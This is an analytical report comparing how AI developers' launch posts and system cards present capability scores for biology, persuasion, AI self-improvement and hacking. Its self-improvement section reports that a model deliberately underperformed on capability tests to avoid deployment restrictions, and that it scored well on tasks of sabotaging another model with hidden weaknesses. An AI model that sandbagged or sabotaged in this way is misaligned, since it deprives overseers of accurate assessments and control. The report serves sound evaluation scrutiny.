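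OpenAI trained Rosalind not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though the model still refuses malicious requests. The main safeguard is that OpenAI offers it only to organisations it has vetted.

OpenAI treats practical laboratory skill as a benefit on some tests and a risk on others. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from 30 October, still has separate chapters for beneficial tests and for the safety framework, with open-ended ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench in the latter. A week later, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, 100 routine tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data, and presented it as part of the company's effort to help scientists understand disease and develop treatments.

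### What these tests say about weapons risk

The most detailed criticism of ProtocolQA as a risk test is in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch AI. The paper appeared soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and examined the biology tests of eight AI developers. Automatically marked question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

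Epoch AI pointed out that FutureHouse designed LAB-Bench to find out whether AI could be a useful research assistant, not to measure dangerous skills. The mistakes in its ProtocolQA questions are artificial, and it is unclear how closely they resemble the mistakes people make in laboratories. The protocols are also public, so someone planning an attack could look up the correct version, and it isn't obvious what a model adds by spotting the error. Epoch AI thought the virology test was much more informative, because its questions often depend on practical experience and their answers should be hard to find online.

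Even a better set of written questions would not test physical skill or access to facilities. Sceptics of AI-assisted weapons argue that laboratory work depends on both, and that the skills can be learned only by doing the work, while the facilities are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Epoch AI thought sceptics may overstate the importance of physical skill, and noted that many people already have access to laboratories.

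Epoch AI concluded that low scores on such tests are a good sign and high scores are highly ambiguous. The tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they made it plausible enough that Epoch AI considered Anthropic's precautions largely justified. That is reasonable, since safeguards can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely.

OpenAI's later tests address part of this criticism. TroubleshootingBench uses protocols that are not available online, so a model cannot look up the correct version, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 still scored higher than most experts. The objections about physical skill and equipment apply equally to TroubleshootingBench.

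Epoch AI's points also weaken the advertisement. A scientist can also look up a published protocol, and an experiment that fails for no obvious reason is much harder to fix than one with a blatant planted error. The 0.83 score is decent evidence that Sonnet 4.5 understood standard procedures, but weaker evidence that a laboratory using the model would waste fewer experiments.

Anthropic had described similar limits in early September, before it launched Claude for Life Sciences. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), it wrote that malicious actors might misuse "the same capabilities" that make AI promising for scientists, and argued that assessing the danger takes more than quiz scores. In the company's trials, some volunteers drafted plans with Claude's help and others had only the internet. The groups with Claude 4 models did much better, but Anthropic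 called such trials imperfect proxies for real situations.

Anthropic had also run an experiment in a real laboratory in 2024. Eight people carried out basic procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement, and a study of eight people could detect only a very large effect. Anthropic concluded that the experiment was not strong evidence for or against uplift, though it might mean that unwritten laboratory knowledge is less of a barrier than many people think. The company was helping to fund a larger study.

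In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic repeated that it was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, or how improvements on a test translate to the real world. Anthropic left these caveats out of the October launch post, though buyers would also have had good reason to want them. If a company doesn't know whether a high-scoring model would help an amateur at the bench, it can't be sure how much that model will help a graduate student there.

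### Anthropic's protein designs

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was advertising finished scientific work more than answers to test questions. On 30 June it released Claude Science, an app that connects its models to the databases and software biologists use. *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) gives no benchmark scores. The company emphasised that users can trace every result back to the code that produced it, and relied on reports from early users. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said that some genetic analyses took about a tenth of the time they used to. The post doesn't discuss biological weapons. The app is not a new model, so buyers who wanted to know about that danger would have had to look up the system cards of the models it runs.

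Seven weeks later, Anthropic published results from the app in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). It describes an attempt to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body and blocking it, so finding a binder can be an early step towards a drug. Claude chose where on each target the binder should attach, ran specialised protein-design programs and selected the most promising candidates, with no scientific guidance after the initial instructions. Two outside companies then made and tested the proteins.

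Claude produced 354 working binders from 1,320 designs and succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. The hit rate, or share of designs that worked, was 22.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 26.7% for Claude Mythos Preview when each handled many targets at once. Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. Anthropic compared these figures with a typical hit rate of 10% to 15%, which it calculated from a public database of protein designs.

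That comparison is rough. Claude's hit rate varied from 0% to 90% depending on the target, so an average depends heavily on which targets the testers choose. Anthropic mostly chose well-studied ones, and it allowed up to 12,500 hours of processing on advanced AI chips for each multi-target run. A better comparison comes from a public competition to design binders for a protein called RBX1. Competitors had a hit rate of 3.7%, while Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 40% on the same target. Anthropic also reported that none of Claude's 90 designs for one bacterial protein was a confirmed binder.

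Unlike Claude for Life Sciences, this post includes a warning. Right after the protein results, Anthropic wrote that the same research skills could help people develop biological weapons, and that protein design was therefore unavailable to the general public in Claude Fable 5. It hoped to offer scientists access through a separate programme. Like OpenAI with Astra's exploit score, Anthropic publicised a skill that it withheld from ordinary users of its most capable model.

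Anthropic had treated a related skill as a sign of danger a year earlier. For the Sonnet 4.5 card, it tested whether the model could complete multi-step computational biology tasks with specialised software, including programs that predict how proteins fold. It listed these tests under AI Safety Level 4, its category for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. Sonnet 4.5 was clearly below the level of concern on three of the six tasks, and Anthropic judged it well below the threshold overall. Like designing binders, these different tasks require a model to run specialised software through many steps without losing track.

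Outside testers also count this ability as relevant to misuse. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol around its limited release in June 2026 to measure abilities that could help someone cause harm. It reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model excelled at carrying out protein-design work.

### OpenAI's protein designs

OpenAI announced its own protein results on 24 November 2026 in a post titled *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Anthropic's Claude had produced its designs by operating specialised programs, whereas OpenAI reported that GPT-6 models could design proteins through reasoning and ordinary code. OpenAI summarised the laboratory results as evidence of binding across five targets.

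The result sounds more modest as a hit rate. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, said that 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets. It compared this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of these proteins, but specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test.

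The choice of comparison again makes a large difference. OpenAI's 10.9% is ordinary compared with the range that Anthropic called typical, but poor compared with RFdiffusion's 19%. Anthropic's 22.6% for Opus 4.8 is well above that range but only slightly better than RFdiffusion's result. These figures come from separate experiments, so they don't give a reliable ranking, and they also measure different things. A drug company that wants binders will care most about the hit rate, while someone asking whether a general-purpose model is learning to do the work of specialised ones may learn more from OpenAI's lower figure.

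OpenAI also reported an unreleased model's score on MotifBench, a computer-based test of designing proteins around a required feature. Of the model's designs, 43.7% met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2, which customers can use, scored slightly lower than RFdiffusion. Laboratory tests had not yet confirmed any of these results.

In June, OpenAI used protein binding as a warning sign. One test in the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card gave the model five similar proteins that specialised software had rated as likely binders. Only one actually bound, and the model had to identify it without knowing how many did. OpenAI reasoned that a model with this expert knowledge could also help with harmful work, and set 50% as the level of concern. Rosalind succeeded 3.1% of the time with four attempts. In November, OpenAI relied on specialised models for a similar step, choosing which designs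 to send to the laboratory, so the announcement is weak evidence that GPT-6.2 had overcome this limit.

The GPT-6.2 launch post, which came out a week before the protein announcement, has no main heading on biology. In the system card, OpenAI sorted the biology tests by purpose, as it did the cyber tests, with separate groups for High and Critical capability.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes passages showing that scores on some of the new tests can be read as achievements or as warnings. In EUREKA-Bench, a model invents computational methods for biology problems such as predicting protein stability. OpenAI said this kind of creativity "could be a gateway to threat-relevant avenues of research". In Bio-Probe, the model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis, and OpenAI described its purpose as helping researchers decide what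 to test.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a less dramatic change in biology. With some safeguards switched off, the model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. That was only about three points more than GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio found mixed changes and no distinct jump in ability. Its knowledge tests did not measure protein design, so the model may have improved there without improving much elsewhere.

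## Are persuasion and AI-research results treated the same way?

OpenAI treats persuasion and AI-research results differently. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its safety framework and gave AI self-improvement its own category, so a high persuasion score no longer counts as a warning under the framework. Self-improvement has tests and capability thresholds. But in February 2026 OpenAI advertised a model's contribution to AI research with stories from its staff, although the model's scores on the self-improvement tests had hardly changed.

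### Two early tests of persuasion

Before the revision, OpenAI's system cards included results from two persuasion tests, ChangeMyView and MakeMePay. ChangeMyView is based on a Reddit forum of the same name, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A model writes a reply to such a post, and human raters judge how persuasive it is compared with replies from the forum's members. In MakeMePay, one AI model plays a con artist and tries to talk another into making a simulated payment.

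Both tests measure persuasion indirectly. A rater can admire an argument without changing his mind, and a model with imaginary money may be easier to persuade than a person with real savings. The forum result would also be more useful in an advertisement. A speechwriter might want a model that argues better than most forum members, but a good result on MakeMePay means that the model is good at fraud.

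### Why OpenAI dropped the category

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and a group that combined chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. For the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote five criteria and decided to track a capability only if the risk meets all of them:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
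- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** people could not have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or have no feasible way to put it right.

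OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it didn't go through the criteria one by one. The last criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because propaganda usually works gradually, opponents can answer it, and people can change their minds again. The harm is also hard to measure. A test might show that a model's arguments move opinion by five points on a 100-point scale, but there is no obvious way to convert five points into deaths or dollars.

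Persuasion comes closer to meeting the other criteria. A model that holds a private, tailored conversation with each of several million voters would do something no campaign could have afforded in 2021. Some of the damage might also be permanent, since an election result would normally stand even if voters later realised they had been manipulated. OpenAI's decision is defensible under its own criteria, but those criteria suit sudden catastrophes better than slow political harm.

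The company also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Its examples were an industry group that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and proposed state laws on the same subject. Such records could help someone recognise a fake photograph, but they would do little for a person whose chatbot is gradually changing her opinions, because she already knows she is talking to an AI.

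### What the change did to persuasion scores

OpenAI promises to publish capability evaluations of major releases for every category it tracks, but that promise no longer covers persuasion. The rules and investigations that replaced the category can restrict what people do with a model, but outsiders can't learn from them how persuasive a new model is. OpenAI said, however, that it would continue to study its models' persuasive abilities.

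As a middle course, OpenAI could have moved persuasion to Research Categories, a second list in the 2025 framework for abilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the five criteria. OpenAI promises to develop better tests for these abilities and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to this list but left persuasion off.

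OpenAI still counts persuasion as dangerous when it is one step in a larger attack. Another Research Category, Long-range Autonomy, covers a model's ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI's definition includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", in which the model tricks people into handing over passwords or access.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". He had considered the coverage of persuasion a strength of the first version, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it, and he objected that persuasion was now not even a Research Category. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, was more cautious. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and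 regulators, or as part of its existing usage rules, and that the effect on politics remained to be seen.

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The level covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. This weakens the argument that persuasion is too diffuse for a safety framework, although writing a threshold is easier than finding a test that shows when a model has crossed it.

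The tables in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra cover nine areas, from computer use to abstract reasoning, and none contains a persuasion test.

### A separate category for AI research

Until 2025, OpenAI counted self-improvement as part of model autonomy. It then separated the two because it considered self-improvement a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk". It was concerned that AI might speed up AI research so much that new abilities and dangers would appear faster than people could identify and control them.

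The danger from faster AI research is indirect, as it is with persuasion, because the severe harm would come from what the resulting models did. Indirectness alone therefore can't explain why OpenAI tracks AI-research capabilities but not persuasion. The better explanation is that OpenAI thinks a loss of human control might be impossible to reverse.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the revision, OpenAI wrote that it expected some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from science, engineering and research, including from the capabilities it tracks. The benefit and the danger of self-improvement are unusually hard to separate. A bank and a thief use an exploit-writing model for different purposes, but when an AI company speeds up its own research, the same work gives it better products and less time to check them.

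A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it either works as a superhuman research scientist or produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

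### SWE-bench as a sales figure and a checkpoint

AI research involves a lot of programming, so a coding score can serve both as an advertisement and as evidence of dangerous AI-research ability. The benchmark SWE-bench gives a model the code from a real open-source project and a description of a problem, then runs tests to check whether the model's changes work. Anthropic used SWE-bench as a headline coding result when it launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In the system card, it used hard problems from the same benchmark as a checkpoint, an early sign that a model might be approaching a dangerous level of skill in AI research.

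The two uses can make the same model look very different. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, ten of them hard, and a model solves 85 of the easier problems and one hard one. It scores 86% overall, which would look excellent in a launch post, but only 10% on the hard problems. Neither figure is misleading if the developer explains it. A programmer with a list of ordinary bugs to fix will care more about the 86%, while someone worried about automated research should look at the 10%.

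Even a perfect score on the hard problems would leave much of research untested. In SWE-bench, someone else has already found the problem and described it. Researchers also have to choose questions worth asking, design experiments and decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake.

### The model that helped to create itself

*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (5 February 2026) described the new coding model as OpenAI's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". Staff had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. The company wrote that its team was "blown away" by how much this had sped up development.

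Further down, OpenAI gave examples. Researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor the training run, track patterns in it and build tools for comparing the model's behaviour with that of earlier models. Engineers used it to find the causes of display errors and slow performance. A data scientist worked with the new model on puzzling results from early user trials, and Codex summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes. OpenAI said many researchers and engineers felt their jobs had changed fundamentally in two months.

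The same day, OpenAI wrote in the system card that it could rule out the High level for self-improvement, based on two evaluations. In Monorepo-Bench, the model has to reproduce changes that programmers made to a large internal OpenAI codebase, and hidden tests check the result, much as in SWE-bench. OpenAI-Proof Q&A has 20 problems that each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. The model gets the relevant code and records and has one attempt to explain what went wrong.

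The table below compares the new model with GPT-5.2-Codex, its predecessor from December 2025, on these tests and on three that OpenAI promoted in the launch post.

| Test | What the model does | Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Solves software problems in four programming languages | 56.8%, up from 56.4% | Launch post |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Works with typed commands | 77.3%, up from 64.0% | Launch post |
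| OSWorld-Verified | Completes tasks on a visual desktop | 64.7%, up from 38.2% | Launch post |
| Monorepo-Bench | Makes changes to OpenAI's own code | Close to its predecessor | System card |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Explains past research and engineering problems | Slightly below its predecessor | System card |

The launch results are consistent with the system card. The model improved greatly at operating a computer, but it was only 0.4 points better on SWE-Bench Pro, the launch test that most resembles Monorepo-Bench. OpenAI advertised that small gain as state-of-the-art performance. The launch post's results table has no score for self-improvement, so the anecdotes are the only evidence for the post's most striking claim.

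Those anecdotes and the rule-out can both be accurate. Most of the examples involve debugging, analysing records and keeping a service running, and a model can be very useful for such work without matching a mid-career research engineer. The examples show that the model contributed to its own development, but not how much it sped up the work, because OpenAI didn't report how long the same jobs would have taken with GPT-5.2-Codex or without AI.

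The anecdotes have one advantage over the tests, which cover isolated tasks. OpenAI defines High by a model's impact on its researchers, and employees who said their jobs had changed fundamentally were describing that kind of impact, however loosely. A test score close to a December model's is also weak evidence of how much the researchers' work has changed since 2024, the comparison the threshold requires. Neither document includes a measurement of the impact itself.

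### Doubts about the rule-out

OpenAI later found problems with both tests. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI said that Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated, meaning that models were scoring too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. A review of OpenAI-Proof Q&A also found that models could not solve some of its problems under the test conditions. The February results are therefore less reassuring than they looked, because a saturated test can hide improvement and an impossible question lowers every model's score. OpenAI did not say that the rule-out was wrong, and Monorepo-Bench may still have had room to show improvement in February.

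A different test in the GPT-5.3-Codex card did show a large gain. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, instructed the model to sabotage another model by retraining it, for instance by adding a hidden weakness. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 when Apollo counted the best of ten attempts, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and it beat human machine-learning practitioners. The tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide the sabotage from people monitoring it. But they require practical skill in AI engineering, and on this evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had more of it than GPT-5.2-Codex.

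Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions testing its abilities, which is known as sandbagging. In some cases it reasoned that a poor result would help it avoid restrictions on its deployment. Apollo's examples came from subjects such as biology and chemistry, so they are not direct evidence about the two self-improvement tests. But they show why a low score can't rule out a dangerous capability unless testers also have reason to think the model was trying.

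### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2

OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement in July 2026. It introduced a new set of tests for that launch and used them again for GPT-6 Astra in September. Four of the tests cover practical AI engineering: writing fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware, training a small language model more quickly, improving an existing model within five hours, and solving 72 machine-learning competition problems.

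In the training test, the score is the proportion of training time the model saves. If the original program takes 100 minutes and the model's version takes 40, the score is 60%. The best human solution scores 72.38%, making training about 3.6 times as fast. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautioned that success with a small model on a single chip doesn't show that Astra could design and run the enormous training projects behind the company's main products.

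The fifth test comes closest to the work OpenAI advertised in February. It contains 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In six of the tasks, the model must rediscover a faulty training environment or misbehaviour by an AI system, without a hint about what to look for. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. OpenAI called this a meaningful improvement over Sol but said it was still below the score that would indicate High capability.

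That result would have made a good advertisement. A company that employs programmers might be impressed by a model that can solve more than three-quarters of such problems, and OpenAI could have added that the bugs came from its own laboratory. But the results tables in the September launch post for Astra include none of the five self-improvement tests, though OpenAI had promoted its model's research work in February without a matching score.

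The closest current pair of documents is the launch post and system card for GPT-6.2, both from 17 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High in AI self-improvement, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not. The two models have the same ratings in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so self-improvement is the only tracked category in which they differ.

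OpenAI sorted the self-improvement tests by purpose in the system card, as it did the cyber and biology tests. It introduced GPT-6.2 Astra to customers as a model for their "hardest projects" and Sol as a model for everyday work. None of the launch post's main headings is about AI research.

A High rating for self-improvement also affects customers less than one for cybersecurity, because it requires only security controls. Buyers are therefore unlikely to notice the rating in their daily work, whereas a security researcher soon notices when a model refuses to write an exploit. OpenAI told customers that a model was instrumental in creating itself. Nine months later, GPT-6.2 Astra received the rating meant to warn of that ability.

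## Are the two documents reporting the same number?

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published two accounts of how well GPT-5.3-Codex solves capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, and they seem to contradict each other. In the launch post, OpenAI listed the model at 77.6% on "Cybersecurity Capture The Flag Challenges", up from 67.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. But in the system card, OpenAI wrote that the new model "matches" GPT-5.2-Codex on professional CTF challenges, "suggesting no material change in peak CTF performance".

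Both statements can be true if the figures come from different challenges, or if OpenAI scored the same challenges in two ways. In the card, OpenAI reported pass@12 from 16 runs of each challenge, as it had for GPT-5.2-Codex. In the launch post, it said only that the models ran at "xhigh", a setting that lets them reason at great length, and didn't give the number of attempts or the source of the challenges.

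### How extra attempts can hide an improvement

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so that a failure doesn't change its chances next time. The probability that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. Its chance of succeeding at least once is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task half the time has an 87.5% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts, and a more than 99.9% chance in twelve. A benchmark score is the average of these chances over all the tasks.

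Suppose two models take a test of 100 tasks, 20 of which neither can solve. Model A solves each of the other 80 with probability 0.84, and model B with probability 0.97. These probabilities are hypothetical, chosen to give scores close to OpenAI's launch figures.

| Hypothetical model | Score with one attempt | Score with twelve attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | about 80% |
| B | 78% | about 80% |

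With twelve attempts, model A almost never misses a task it can solve, so B's greater reliability makes no visible difference. The discrepancy could arise if OpenAI allowed one attempt in the launch table and twelve in the card, but its documents don't show that this is the cause.

A single-attempt score is useful to a customer who wants the job done the first time. Pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, gives a higher figure and is useful for a safety assessment, because a patient attacker may need only one success. Reliability also matters for safety. On CVE-Bench, the single-attempt test of breaking into web applications, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, a difference of about one challenge. This is weak evidence that reliability did not improve much, although both scores were close to the maximum.

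The formula applies to one task at a time and gives the wrong answer for an average score. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave GPT-5.5 a set of expert-level security tasks. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% with one attempt and 90.5% with five. From the 66.7% score, the formula would predict 99.6% with five attempts. The real score was lower because the tasks vary in difficulty, and extra attempts help little with those the model almost never solves.

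Extra attempts don't always bring two models closer together, either. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on the same AISI tasks with one attempt and 71.4% with five, so GPT-5.5's lead grew from 14 points to 19, though both leads are uncertain because the margins of error were between 13 and 20 points. On SRE-Bench, the test of working out how a program functions without its source code, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 32 points with one attempt and by just over 30 with four. Twelve attempts would hide an improvement only if the weaker model could already solve, at least occasionally, nearly all the tasks that the stronger one can.

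It is also unclear how OpenAI turned 16 runs into a score for 12 attempts. The usual method averages over every possible group of 12 runs. If a model succeeds once in 16 runs, that success falls in three-quarters of the groups, so the task adds 0.75 to the total. But OpenAI wrote that it recorded the score "over the best set of rollouts" (runs). If it picked the most favourable 12, one success would earn full credit.

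### Different challenges under a similar name

The launch table may instead have used harder challenges. In December 2025, OpenAI called its test the "Professional" CTF evaluation in both the launch post and the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex. The February launch table does not include the word "Professional".

OpenAI did use different challenges two months later. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 88.1% on an internal CTF test, compared with 83.7% for GPT-5.4. According to a footnote, the test combined the hardest challenges from the system cards with additional hard ones. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.5 system card that the model had saturated the professional CTF test. If the February launch table also used an expanded set, GPT-5.3-Codex could have improved on the added challenges while matching its predecessor on the old ones.

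The ranking of the older models also suggests that the two February results come from different measurements. In December, OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex as its strongest model yet on professional CTF challenges, partly because it could work coherently for longer. In the February launch table, it scored 67.4%, slightly below the general-purpose GPT-5.2 at 67.7%. Different challenges or a different number of attempts could have removed its lead.

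### The version of the model

Developers often test several versions of a model before release. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested snapshots (copies saved at different points in training), including helpful-only versions, versions with safety training and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on weapons questions and others on hacking or independent work. To be cautious, Anthropic counted scores from any snapshot in its final assessment of the model's capabilities.

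Suppose one snapshot scores 60% in biology and 40% in hacking, while another scores 50% and 55%. The assessment would use the 60% and the 55%, even though neither snapshot achieved both. Taking the best score from each never lowers the result. This is sensible for a risk assessment, where missing a dangerous skill is worse than overstating one, but no customer can buy a model with both scores.

Anthropic printed the released model's results in the system card unless it stated otherwise. The printed figure can therefore be lower than the one the company considered when choosing safeguards. A launch post and a system card could show the same percentage even if the company considered a higher one in its safety decision.

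A helpful-only version scores higher only on tests where the released model refuses to cooperate. Anthropic watched for refusals during Sonnet 4.5's hacking tests and found that they did not reduce its performance, so the choice of version probably mattered little there.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another government testing body, both the launch version and one that refused less. When the centre's experts explored the model's hacking skills, they used the launch version and, when it refused, used the other for help. Their findings are therefore closer to what someone could do after getting past the refusals, which makes them useful for assessing risk but less informative for an ordinary customer.

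### Tools, time and money

Better tools usually raise a score. Two OpenAI system cards use the same name for the open-ended ProtocolQA test, in which models explain how to fix a failed experiment, but the models had different tools. In December, OpenAI let models search the web, though it blocked some sites and checked for cheating. In February, it turned web search off for its Codex models so that they couldn't find the answers online. Allowing search makes the test more like real work, for a scientist or for someone with bad intentions, while turning it off measures more directly what the model can do by itself.

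The software around a model can have a similar effect. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce old software flaws, Anthropic got a better result from Claude Sonnet 4 than the benchmark's creators had. Anthropic thought its own supporting software was more effective. It also let the model start afresh up to ten times with a summary of its earlier work, whereas the creators stopped it after 100 steps.

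Different software also complicates an outside check on GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* judged the model "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex at hacking, which fits the system card better than the launch table. According to OpenAI, Irregular ran the new model in OpenAI's Codex software with web search and told it to continue when it gave up. Irregular ran the older models in its own software. On network attacks, the new model scored 86% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 68%, but their scores were within three points of each other on the other two kinds of exercise. Some of the 18-point difference may come from the software.

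A spending limit lowers a score but makes it more useful to a buyer with a fixed budget. Sonnet 4.5's CyberGym score more than doubled when Anthropic removed the $2 limit and allowed 30 attempts. The additional attempts probably account for most of the rise, because Anthropic reported that the average attempt without the limit cost $1.53. The higher score better represents what a determined attacker could do.

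Even generous limits can lower a model's score. AISI let GPT-5.5 process up to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt at its shorter tasks. OpenAI reported that performance was still improving at that limit, and described its own test results as a "lower bound for potential capabilities".

Launch posts sometimes use generous settings as well. For the Astra launch tables, OpenAI reported the highest score at any level of reasoning effort, so a customer who uses only one setting may not match every number. A cautious or typical figure would be more useful to most buyers.

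### The tasks that count

Changing the tasks can raise or lower a score even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's Cyber Range had 11 simulated networks, or scenarios, in December, and OpenAI added four for the February card. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 runs.

| Model | On the 11 December scenarios | On all 15 February scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 (81.8%) | 9 (60.0%) |
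| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 (72.7%) | 8 (53.3%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 (90.9%) | 12 (80.0%) |

The two older models solved none of the new scenarios, so their percentages fell by about 20 points. GPT-5.3-Codex solved three more scenarios than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its 80.0% in the February card looks slightly worse than the older model's 81.8% in the December card. The harder set is better for risk assessment because it leaves more room to detect new skills, but it makes comparisons with earlier documents misleading.

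Scores on the same scenario aren't always comparable. In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had solved the Leaked Token scenario by an unintended route. OpenAI closed that route before testing GPT-5.3-Codex, which failed the scenario. The February table still counts the older model's pass, so it slightly understates the newer model's improvement.

A missing test can have the opposite effect. OpenAI had not fully tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on the new scenarios, and explained in the GPT-5.4 card that the model's 47% score assumed failure on them. OpenAI expected the model to fail, so the assumption may be correct, but any error would make newer models look better by comparison.

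Developers also leave tasks out for practical reasons, which can raise or lower the reported score. OpenAI could not run six of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges because of technical problems. With those six included, GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 90% could have been anywhere from 76.5%, if it had failed them all, to 91.5%, if it had solved them all.

### Refusals

A model that refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 56 of the other 70 correctly scores 56% if refusals count as failures, 80% if the testers exclude the refused questions, and 86% if refusals count as successes. The lowest figure is the most useful to a customer, who gets no help from a refusal. The highest is the most cautious for a risk assessment, because the model might be able to correctly answer every question it refused.

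When OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold, it counts refusals as successes, along with replies that leave out the risky part of an answer. This made a large difference on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge. GPT-5.2 Thinking avoided fully answering 30% of the questions, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI said this explained GPT-5.2 Thinking's apparently weaker result.

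In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI published scores with and without refusals counted as successes. Three models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, beat the expert baseline of 80% when refusals counted as successes, and all three fell below it when they didn't. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say in a launch post that experts still did better, and treat the same models as above expert level in a risk report.

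### Rival models in the Astra launch tables

Comparisons with other companies' models add another difficulty, because those models have their own safeguards. In the launch tables for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dealt with this in three ways when testing Anthropic's Claude Fable models:

- For ExploitGym, it listed scores from the less restricted Mythos under Fable's name.
- For a health test, it used answers from another model, Claude Opus 5, when Anthropic's safeguards blocked Fable 5.1.
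- For three science tests, it left Fable's results blank because the models had refused most of the questions.

Using Mythos probably raised the score, since Fable would have refused some of the tasks. That was reasonable for comparing raw ability, because OpenAI had also tested Astra without its production safeguards. The health score of 58.1% is harder to interpret because it reflects both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Leaving the score blank avoids both problems, but readers who miss the footnote won't learn that a scientist using Fable would often get no answer.

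The time limits may also have differed. OpenAI removed ExploitGym's six-hour limit for Astra and Sol, and the footnote doesn't mention Anthropic's models. OpenAI said its own models were fast enough that removing the limit made little difference.

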